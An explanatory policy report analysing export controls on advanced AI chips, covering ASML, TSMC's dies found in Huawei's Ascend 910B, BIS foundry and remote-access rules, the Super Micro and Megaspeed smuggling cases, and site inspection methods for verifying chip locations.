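ASML can stop a chip factory from expanding by refusing to sell it new machines, and can reduce its output by also refusing service. Suppose a factory has 20 immersion machines and plans to buy five more each year. If ASML sells it no more, the factory has 20 machines after two years instead of 30, but it can make as many chips as before. If ASML also stops servicing them, and faults put one machine in ten out of use each year, about 16 are left after two years. The real rate would depend on the factory's stock of parts and the skill of its technicians. Turning a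 blank wafer into advanced chips takes roughly three months, so output would fall some time after machines began to fail.

The refusal can also come too late, because a Chinese factory that expected to lose its supplier could spend the MATCH Act's 150 days buying parts.

After delivery, ASML's feedback comes mostly from servicing. A visiting engineer can confirm that a machine is at its licensed location and see how worn it is. But the pattern on the wafer comes from a mask, a plate that the factory supplies, and the machine works the same way whether the mask is for a phone chip or an AI chip. ASML can therefore be a controller of a factory's capacity to make advanced chips, but it has little basis for judging what the factory makes or who buys it.

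If ASML withdraws its engineers, it also loses most of this feedback. A government that wants to restrict servicing has to weigh the drop in the factory's output against knowing less about the factory.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

A foundry receives the customer's design, so it should know more than ASML about what the chips are for. But that knowledge can be of little help, as in the case of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor.

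American rules forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, a Chinese company, in September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. A die is a single piece of silicon with its circuits, and a finished processor may contain several. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department. According to Reuters, the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

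By then many dies had left the factory. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated the total at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so the dies would be enough for between 1 and 1.5 million processors if none went to waste. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales.

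As a loss scenario, the case starts with a false process model, TSMC's belief that it was making a permitted chip for a permitted customer. To correct that belief, TSMC needed to know who would receive the dies and what processor they would go into. A foundry may not know either when another company does the packaging, which puts the dies in a protective case with their connections and often with memory.

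TechInsights was outside the control structure and had no duty to monitor TSMC's customers, and nobody in the supply chain had arranged for this feedback. It found the die only after Huawei had built it into a product, too late for TSMC to withhold the dies.

Heim told Reuters that TSMC should not have made an AI chip for a company based in China, given the risk that the chip would end up with Huawei. On this view, TSMC had enough information but made a bad decision. If he is right, a stricter rule about which orders to accept would have been more useful than better tracking of dies.

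### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a stricter rule in January 2025, and explains in the preamble to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) why the previous approach had failed. Guidance in place since October 2023 required foundries to investigate any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. But chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance threshold, and the guidance didn't help foundries check what customers told them about those chips.

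BIS also found that a foundry often could not check how fast a customer's chip would be. Its contract might forbid it from analysing the design file, and even with the file it might struggle to work out the speed. A customer could also order a die just below the transistor limit and have a packaging company build it into something faster. So BIS based the new rule on quantities that companies in the supply chain can measure for themselves.

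The foundry goes through these steps:

1. It checks how it will make the chip. The rule covers logic chips, which do calculations, if they are of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer. It also covers logic chips whose transistors are not flat.
2. It presumes that any such chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, whatever the customer says.
3. It looks for one of three grounds for setting the presumption aside.
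4. If it finds none, it treats the chip as restricted and applies for a licence wherever the export of a restricted chip needs one.

| Ground | Who vouches for the chip | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved, or one that counts as authorised | An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, has no parent in China, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS |
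| Transistor count by the foundry | The foundry, which packages the chip itself outside China | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| Transistor count by a trusted packager | A packaging company that BIS has approved | The same limit |

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. The list of approved packagers had 24, including TSMC.

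Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The rule takes the number that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre and multiplies it by the area of the die. With a process that fits 90 million per square millimetre:

- One die of 200 mm²: 200 × 90 million = 18 billion, below the limit.
- Two such dies in one package: 2 × 18 billion = 36 billion, above it.

The count applies to the finished package, so a customer can't stay below the limit by splitting one large die into two and joining them in the same package. The customer might still put several separate packages on one circuit board, though data moves more slowly between packages than within one.

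The transistor count is only a stand-in for performance, but the company that packages the chip can verify it without relying on the customer. For comparison, Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre AI chip released in 2020, has 54 billion transistors.

The rule also changes what a foundry must do when it lacks information about a customer. Before 2025, a foundry with no evidence against a customer could ship, so missing feedback led to an unsafe control action. Under the presumption, the foundry must hold the order instead. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have been an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have had to stop its order for a processor the size of the A100 even if it did not suspect a link to Huawei.

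Foundries now also report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they have sold to authorised designers, listing product names and quantities. They also fill in a know-your-customer (KYC) form, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If a "yes" answer remains unresolved, the foundry must investigate further. BIS put these duties on foundries because few foundries can make such chips, while the designers they serve are far more numerous. Heim, Fist and colleagues applied the same reasoning to cloud companies.

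Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval, and could then have stayed authorised for only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. For most of 2026, therefore, some designers that BIS had not vetted could still release a chip on their own word.

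### What changed in November 2026

The January 2025 rule still let a Chinese designer use TSMC's advanced processes if the finished chip was small enough. The Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two US senators, one from each party, called for tighter rules to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

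The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) remote access rule deals mainly with cloud computing but also amends the foundry rule. According to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the change gives the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. Whether the change applies depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

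The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the two transistor-count grounds no longer apply to designers with a location or parent in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the trusted-designer ground. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia, dividing an AI chip into parts below the limit, and ordering the parts from foundries in Taiwan or South Korea.

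For example, suppose a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company orders a television chip with 5 billion transistors on a 12-nanometre process. On 18 November TSMC could have packaged the chip, confirmed the transistor count and shipped it without a licence. From 19 November the count no longer removed the need for a licence. The subsidiary could not become an approved designer, because BIS does not accept companies with a Chinese parent. A Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could still apply for approval.

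Within a day, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people cited in a Reuters report, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers could generally still order chips on the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, but if this is correct, Chinese AI designers were still getting advanced chips from TSMC two years after the discovery in the Ascend 910B.

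Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, notes that the new rule also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars, many of which use 16- or 14-nanometre processes. A foundry that withholds a television chip harms a customer with a lawful use for it. BIS accepted more of these false alarms in order to miss fewer AI chips.

The foundry's decision now depends much more on who owns the customer. In its guidance, TSMC tells staff to look more closely at parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders from subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. This information is harder to verify than a transistor count. Until at least the end of 2026, a front company in Taiwan could pass as an authorised designer if it hid its Chinese parent well enough. TSMC would then again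 be making a permitted chip for a customer it wrongly believed was permitted.

### Chinese chipmaking as a limit on control

These controls may weaken themselves by creating customers for Chinese competitors that could one day replace ASML and TSMC. A Chinese designer that can't use TSMC has a strong reason to pay SMIC to improve its process, and a Chinese foundry that fears losing access to ASML's engineers has a reason to buy Chinese machines. If those competitors succeeded, refusals by ASML and TSMC would no longer affect who got advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also lose the information that comes with a sale, such as the foundry's reports to BIS.

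Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese output is still small. In the Voronoi figures for the last quarter of 2025, Huawei's share of the five largest designers' shipments was about 3%. For 2026 the best-known figure is a plan. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to have up to 1.6 million Ascend dies that year, including dies already in stock. Two dies make an Ascend 910C, which has about 80% of an H100's rated speed:

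1.6 million dies ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 640,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia shipped more than four times as many in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Huawei's stock may also have included some of the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. If so, the plan overstates what Chinese factories can produce on their own.

The comparison with Nvidia shows that the controls have not yet been self-defeating, but it doesn't show that they are working. That would require an estimate of how many AI chips China would have made or bought without them. The Chinese government was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the 2022 controls, so some of the growth since then would have happened anyway. A small share of world output may also be enough to train a dangerous model. At 40% of peak speed, 640,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under five days, if one developer had them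 all and could make them work together.

TSMC would probably lose control before ASML. TSMC loses its influence over a Chinese designer as soon as the designer moves its orders to SMIC, but SMIC's advanced production still depends on ASML's immersion machines. Until Chinese companies can build and maintain comparable machines, ASML and the governments that regulate it keep some influence over AI chips made entirely in China.

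## Nvidia and server makers: export checks and chip smuggling

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, a large American company whose identity nobody doubts. The danger of diversion comes later, as the chips pass through server makers, resellers and data centres to a user. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting hold of computers containing Nvidia chips.

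### From order to delivery

A typical order for AI servers goes through these steps:

1. A data centre operator or a reseller orders servers from a server maker such as Super Micro, which orders the chips from Nvidia.
2. Each seller screens its own customer. Its staff compare names with the Entity List, look up the owners and ask what the hardware is for.
3. The exporter works out whether the sale needs a licence. That depends on the chip, the destination, the location of the buyer's headquarters and the intended use.
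4. If the sale needs one, the exporter applies to BIS and holds the goods until the agency decides.
5. The exporter ships the goods and declares the buyer and the destination on the export papers.
6. After delivery, the seller or BIS may inspect the site.

Nvidia has a global team that evaluates potential sales and looks for warning signs, according to Jensen Huang's written testimony to the Senate (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

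In a control structure, these steps form two loops that meet at the server maker. Nvidia controls which server makers get chips, and each server maker controls who gets its servers. The buyer may then resell or rent the servers to someone unknown to both companies.

### When a sale needs a licence

| Sale of advanced AI chips | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chips to a buyer in China | Forbidden in practice |
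| H200 chips to a buyer in China | Possible with a licence, and the US government takes a 25% fee |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | Needs a licence |
| To a buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needs a licence |
| To a buyer in one of those five countries whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States | Needs no licence, but the exporter must report the sale |

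The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow H200 sales to China for a fee (described in the NBC News story *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case. Its conditions included testing of the chips by an American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

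China had still received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Feith, a former national security official who favours tighter controls, suspected that Beijing was holding up the sales as much as Washington was. Some Chinese officials may want their country's AI companies to rely on Huawei, and some companies may already be getting better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. The fee also creates a conflict of goals, because the U.S. government now earns money from approving sales it restricts on security grounds.

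The five-country requirement is part of the remote access rule of 19 November 2026. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

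Under the exception, American cloud companies don't have to apply for a licence each time they equip a data centre in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that it can apply to the end user or to the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the goods. Either way, an American headquarters counts as a sign that the buyer is trustworthy. The exception could therefore help a smuggler who sets up a convincing American front. One of the Justice Department's smuggling cases concerns a supposed property company in Florida.

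### What the law means by knowledge

Before 19 November 2026, an exporter could send AI servers to an ordinary Malaysian buyer without a licence. The sale was illegal only if the exporter knew the servers would go on to a forbidden place or user, so its legality depended on what counted as knowing.

The export regulations define knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind", for instance by instructing sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the goods' real destination.

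Under the same guidance, an exporter may generally accept what a customer says without checking it if nothing about the order looks suspicious. A server maker could therefore ship to Malaysia on the customer's word, and the less it happened to learn, the fewer warning signs it would have to resolve. Foundries lost this freedom in January 2025, when BIS told them to presume that an advanced chip is restricted.

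The five-country requirement changes server sales in a similar way. An exporter now needs a licence to sell to a Malaysian buyer, regardless of what it believes about that buyer, unless the exception applies. The rule also requires chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China or another country of concern directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

### Where Nvidia's view ends

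Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, the year to January 2025, shows how little a sales record can reveal about where chips are. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, a commentary in Fortune, Caro (2026) notes that Nvidia booked $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%.

$23.7 billion is 18% of about $132 billion, and 2% of that total is about $2.6 billion. So at least $21 billion of goods were invoiced to Singapore but shipped elsewhere. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is lawful and common among multinational companies. The gap is therefore not evidence of smuggling, but an analyst could not have used these figures to tell whether chips went to Texas or Shenzhen.

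Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. In its latest annual report, as Caro notes, Nvidia warns that the goods may still go to a different address or end user. The new figures are more useful for identifying the ultimate buyer, but no better for locating the hardware.

At the Senate hearing, Huang said the problem arose after Nvidia's own sales, once manufacturers had built the chips into systems for data centres and cloud companies. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Senator Andy Kim asked about customers who rent computing power from those companies, Huang answered, "they're not my customers". Under the four-part test for a controller, Nvidia clearly controls its sales to server makers. Beyond those sales, it can still act by cutting off a server maker that supplies smugglers, but it has little feedback about when to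 do so.

### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men in what Feith calls potentially the largest export-control case in American history. The three were Wally Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Steven Chang, who was general manager of its Taiwan business; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced AI chips, and that at least $510 million worth of them went illegally to China. Feith says the route ran through Malaysia.

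EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' account of an inspection in which Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. At eight chips each, that would be 16,856 AI chips. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in South-East Asia.

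The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Prosecutors describe a recording from 18 December, the day before the visit, of Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then allegedly answered questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. Under a plea agreement of 12 November 2026, he must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. The case against both men is still unproven. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

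If the allegations are true, the main unsafe control action was that Super Micro kept supplying the intermediary. Its compliance team believed that earlier deliveries were still where the buyer claimed. Inspectors who count cases and read stickers see only what the buyer has arranged, so they needed information from the machines themselves to discover that the servers were elsewhere. The Commerce Department's inspection had the same weakness, so it added little protection.

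A better inspection need not be much longer. Suppose one server in five at a site is a dummy. The inspector picks servers at random, switches each one on and reads its identity from the chips inside. The probability of missing every dummy is:

- With 10 servers: 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11, or about one in nine.
- With 30 servers: 0.8<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.001, or about one in 800.

Inspecting servers works only if the inspector chooses which ones to check, because a buyer could otherwise show only the real ones. An inspection also can't detect what happens after the inspector leaves, which is one reason for interest in chips that can report their location.

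Better inspections would not have fixed everything, because prosecutors accuse a founder and a senior manager. They allege that some people at Super Micro knew where the servers were, while the staff responsible for stopping improper sales did not. STPA usually gives each controller one process model, so here the analyst should draw the compliance team and the sales managers as separate controllers, connected by an information channel that someone could block.

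### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Its chief executive was Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

We can reconstruct what each controller knew, and when, from two official accounts. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the American dates in a joint statement on 16 November. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) covers the Singaporean side.

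| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin their own investigation into possible false declarations about servers |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed. BIS inspects the company and interviews Alice Huang, and Singapore learns for the first time of the American interest in it |
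| February 2026 | Singapore's police conclude that they have too little evidence to show she committed an offence over the declarations |
| November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

By early December 2026, none of these authorities had announced that Megaspeed sent chips to China. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not assert in the rule that any diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Singapore's police found that the servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and were investigating whether the servers then went elsewhere. They gave Alice Huang a stern warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information to play down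 her role, and barred her from returning. The day after the American listing, Singapore's prime minister confirmed that the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, according to Wong's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

If diversion did occur, there were two unsafe control actions. First, Nvidia and its server makers kept supplying Megaspeed until June 2025 or later, believing that the hardware would stay with a genuine cloud company but lacking confirmation that the servers were running at the stated sites. Second, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List too late, about 17 months after its own inspectors had visited.

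BIS could also act without a public listing by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a licence. Nvidia says it received no such letter about Megaspeed and blocked the company voluntarily (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). For some months in 2024 and 2025, the agency had a suspicion about Megaspeed that, as far as the public record shows, it had not shared with Nvidia.

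An investigator may have good reason to keep quiet, since a supplier's sudden refusal to sell would alert the suspect, who could then hide the hardware or destroy records. But more hardware may ship with each month of silence. A confidential letter to the supplier limits the damage only if the supplier can delay an order without revealing why.

Nvidia's block was also much weaker than the listing. It stopped only Nvidia's own sales, and resellers with servers in stock had no legal duty to do the same. The listing requires any seller to get a licence for items covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. But the listing applies only to seven named companies, which could try to avoid it by setting up new subsidiaries. A rule that automatically covered foreign companies at least half owned by a listed one might have prevented this. Feith testified in June 2026 that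 the Trump administration shelved the rule after China threatened retaliation.

### Other prosecutions

According to the joint statement, six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration involve seventeen defendants. EconoTimes reviewed five of the prosecutions, including the Super Micro case, which have fourteen defendants in total. Some defendants have pleaded guilty or received judgments, and in one case a court excluded key evidence. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought a separate case against nine people in August 2026.

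The last three columns apply STPA to the prosecutors' allegations.

| Case | Allegation | Unsafe control action | False belief | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, acted as the buyer of chips bound for China | A supplier filled the order | The property company was the real customer | Evidence that the buyer had a data centre or a use for one |
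| Los Angeles | The smugglers labelled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore, which did not then require a licence | Officials let the shipments leave | The chips would stay in the country on the label | Confirmation of delivery from someone other than the buyer |
| Houston | A warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and attached the label of SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist | Carriers accepted the boxes for export | The boxes held unrestricted goods | A look inside the boxes, or a search for the manufacturer |
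| Keelung | 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China | Sellers released the servers | The servers would stay outside China | The location of each server after the sale |

In all four cases, the false belief was based on information the buyer or shipper supplied, such as a company name, a label or an address. Reading the same papers more carefully might have caught the property company, but would have done little to catch the Los Angeles shipments, whose papers looked valid.

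The new five-country licence requirement would most clearly have affected the Los Angeles case among the three American ones, because it covers shipments to Malaysia and Singapore. It would have helped less in Tampa, where the buyer was an American company. It would not have stopped someone in Houston who was willing to disguise the product, because an official has no reason to ask for a licence for a box that seems to contain ordinary electronics.

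### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Court cases give only a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. If each chip, including its share of the server, cost $40,000, the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case would contain about 12,750 chips, and the whole $2.5 billion order would contain about 62,500. If the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each would count for more than two H100s.

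Estimates of total smuggling are far higher. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate, which Feith cited to the Senate, covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025 and ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median is about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power.

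Nobody can observe the total directly, so analysts infer it from partial evidence such as court records, press reports and resellers' offers, and guess how much smuggling leaves no trace. This is why the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. The estimates also use different units, so comparing 140,000 chips with 660,000 H100-equivalents doesn't by itself show how fast the trade grew.

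NBC News reports from the same Epoch AI study that smuggled chips equal at least 25% of those that Chinese AI companies obtained legally. That sounds lower than a third of the total, but the two figures are compatible:

- If 660,000 is a third of the total, the other two thirds come to about 1.3 million.
- The low estimate is then 290,000 ÷ 1.3 million ≈ 22% of that amount, close to the "at least 25%".
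- The median is 660,000 ÷ 1.3 million ≈ 50%.

Even the median is a small part of Nvidia's business. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, Nvidia shipped more than four times as many H100-equivalents as smugglers are thought to have moved in all the years up to then. Smuggling on this scale could therefore be very important to China but barely noticeable in Nvidia's sales figures. The median is also about equal to the 640,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei planned to produce in 2026, so stopping the smuggling could matter as much as holding back Chinese chipmaking for a year.

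### What Huang told Congress

In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He added that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and nobody could put one in a backpack. He also said that Nvidia's customers monitored themselves very carefully because they wanted to keep buying its products. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks later asked whether these comments had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

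The backpack argument was weak even then. Freight companies routinely carry two-ton loads, and the smugglers in these cases allegedly used them, with false buyers or labels. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records the same month, May 2025. Public accounts do not establish whether Huang knew of the request when he spoke.

On 1 December 2026, House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for 11 hours. In his prepared statement, he still maintained that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. The Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said that by the end of the day Huang had agreed that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Two days later, Huang told the Senate that "computers are being smuggled with our chips". PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) treats this statement as one of the main points of the hearing.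 In his written testimony, Huang now used the past tense about Megaspeed, writing that he "did not believe" it was diverting chips.

Nvidia says it complied with export law. Huang says it sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this on 6 December and said that Nvidia had helped with investigations of other companies, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). He also said the department would charge anyone at Nvidia it found had committed a crime, according to Ma's *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (2026).

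Belief is a narrower standard than the one in the export regulations, which also cover cases where a company consciously disregarded, or avoided learning about, something highly probable. Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists had written to Blanche in November to ask whether Nvidia "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. The question implies an accusation, but the letter is not evidence that it is true. House Republicans reported that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. The chief executive of a company this size might well not know such details, so it matters more for oversight whether anyone at Nvidia knew them and had the power to stop a sale.

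An analyst can apply STPA without deciding whether anyone is guilty, because a system can fail even when every part works to specification, as with the Mars Polar Lander. Nvidia could have obeyed every rule and sold only to customers it trusted, and still have supplied a large share of China's smuggled computing power.

In November Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export control. Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. The compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. That should make it harder to put a sales target ahead of a compliance warning. The committee could become a controller over Nvidia's management, but only if it has information that management did not select. These changes mostly strengthen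 Nvidia's decisions about its own customers. To learn about its customers' customers, Nvidia will need records from server makers or readings from the chips. It has a product for collecting those readings, Fleet Intelligence, but Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it.

### BIS as the controller above

In her opening statement, Warren asked how Huang had put national security at risk and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS sets the limits for Nvidia and the server makers, so an analyst should examine its control actions and feedback in the same way as theirs.

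BIS has a small budget and staff for the job. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2024 for export controls on every kind of product. That is less than 1% of what Nvidia billed to customers in Singapore alone the following year. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia, although several alleged smuggling routes pass through the region. A single officer can visit only a small fraction of the sites that receive AI servers, and a smuggler who gets notice of a visit can prepare for it.

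Some failures came from the rules themselves. Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, wherever those companies were located. Feith explains that in January 2025 the Biden administration moved those restrictions into a larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule without formally replacing it. A Chinese company in China still couldn't buy Blackwell chips, but its subsidiary in Malaysia apparently could. BIS didn't state that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026, and the November rule then formally restored the requirement.

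In STPA terms, BIS ended one control action and accidentally ended another that depended on it. In this scenario, the exporter can check the buyer thoroughly, learn that the owner is Chinese and ship the servers believing the law allows it, so the exporter is not at fault. Some of the chips that reached Chinese companies during that year may therefore not have been smuggled.

Feith also complained that BIS was on course to add fewer names to the Entity List in 2026 than in any year of the past decade, even as evidence of smuggling grew. The administration points to its prosecutions and to penalties that it says are eighteen times higher than under Biden. Both claims can be correct, since they concern different tools. The Entity List can stop the next shipment, while prosecutions and fines come after the goods have shipped, though they may deter others. Neither figure measures the share of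 smuggling that the authorities catch.

Responsibility at the top is also unclear. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the remote access rule, attributes the rule's drafting and direction to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. An agency running a rule it didn't write may be slower to notice when the rule isn't working, and the department that wrote it doesn't receive the licence applications. Those applications will now include AI chip sales to most buyers in five more countries. BIS will need staff to tell real data centres from invented ones, because if it relies on documents alone, smugglers with convincing paperwork will get licences.

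BIS also depends on other governments for its feedback. Its inspection of Megaspeed was voluntary, and Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Information has also been slow to reach Singapore from the United States. Singapore's police wanted records from Super Micro to check the companies' declarations, but found its cooperation limited. They asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and have repeated the request several times since September. The Ministry of Home Affairs said they had received little help as of 12 November 2026.

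## Locating chips after they are sold

BIS would depend less on foreign police and sellers' paperwork if it had its own feedback about where chips are. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported that once a chip had left the country, nobody could reliably find out where it was or who owned it. In a control structure, this gap is a missing feedback arrow from the data centre to the seller and BIS. Visits to the data centre or location data sent by the chips can supply that feedback.

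### What a site visit can establish

An inspector compares the chips at a site with a list. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend this procedure:

1. Before the visit, the data centre's owner sends in its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks, the delivery records and the names of the staff who will show the inspector round.
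2. On site, the inspector checks those people's identities and picks a random sample of chips. The inspector then compares serial numbers, tests that the machines work and looks for labels that someone has moved.
3. The inspector photographs the equipment with a camera that records the time and place.
4. The inspector reports any discrepancies to BIS, which can use the report when it plans the next visit or renews a licence.

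The second step is partly a response to the dummy servers and the false law-firm assistant in the Super Micro case.

Inspectors often lack a good list of the chips they should find at a site. BIS's records show how many chips a customer has received over the years, but not how many should be at a particular site today, and BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. An inspector can still notice a gross mismatch, such as a building too small for the chips its owner has bought.

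At best, a visit establishes that certain chips were at a site on a certain day, and it provides no information about undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because they relied heavily on visits to known facilities.

If it takes five minutes to find a chip's server and read its identity from the hardware, an inspector with six hours on site can check 72 chips a day, and a site with 16,000 chips would take 222 days. A random sample is much quicker. If 1% of the chips are missing or fake, the probability that a sample of 300 includes none of them is:

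0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05

So in just over four days, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one. BIS's single officer for the region could visit 40 sites a year, at one a week for 40 weeks, and each site would then go unwatched until the next visit.

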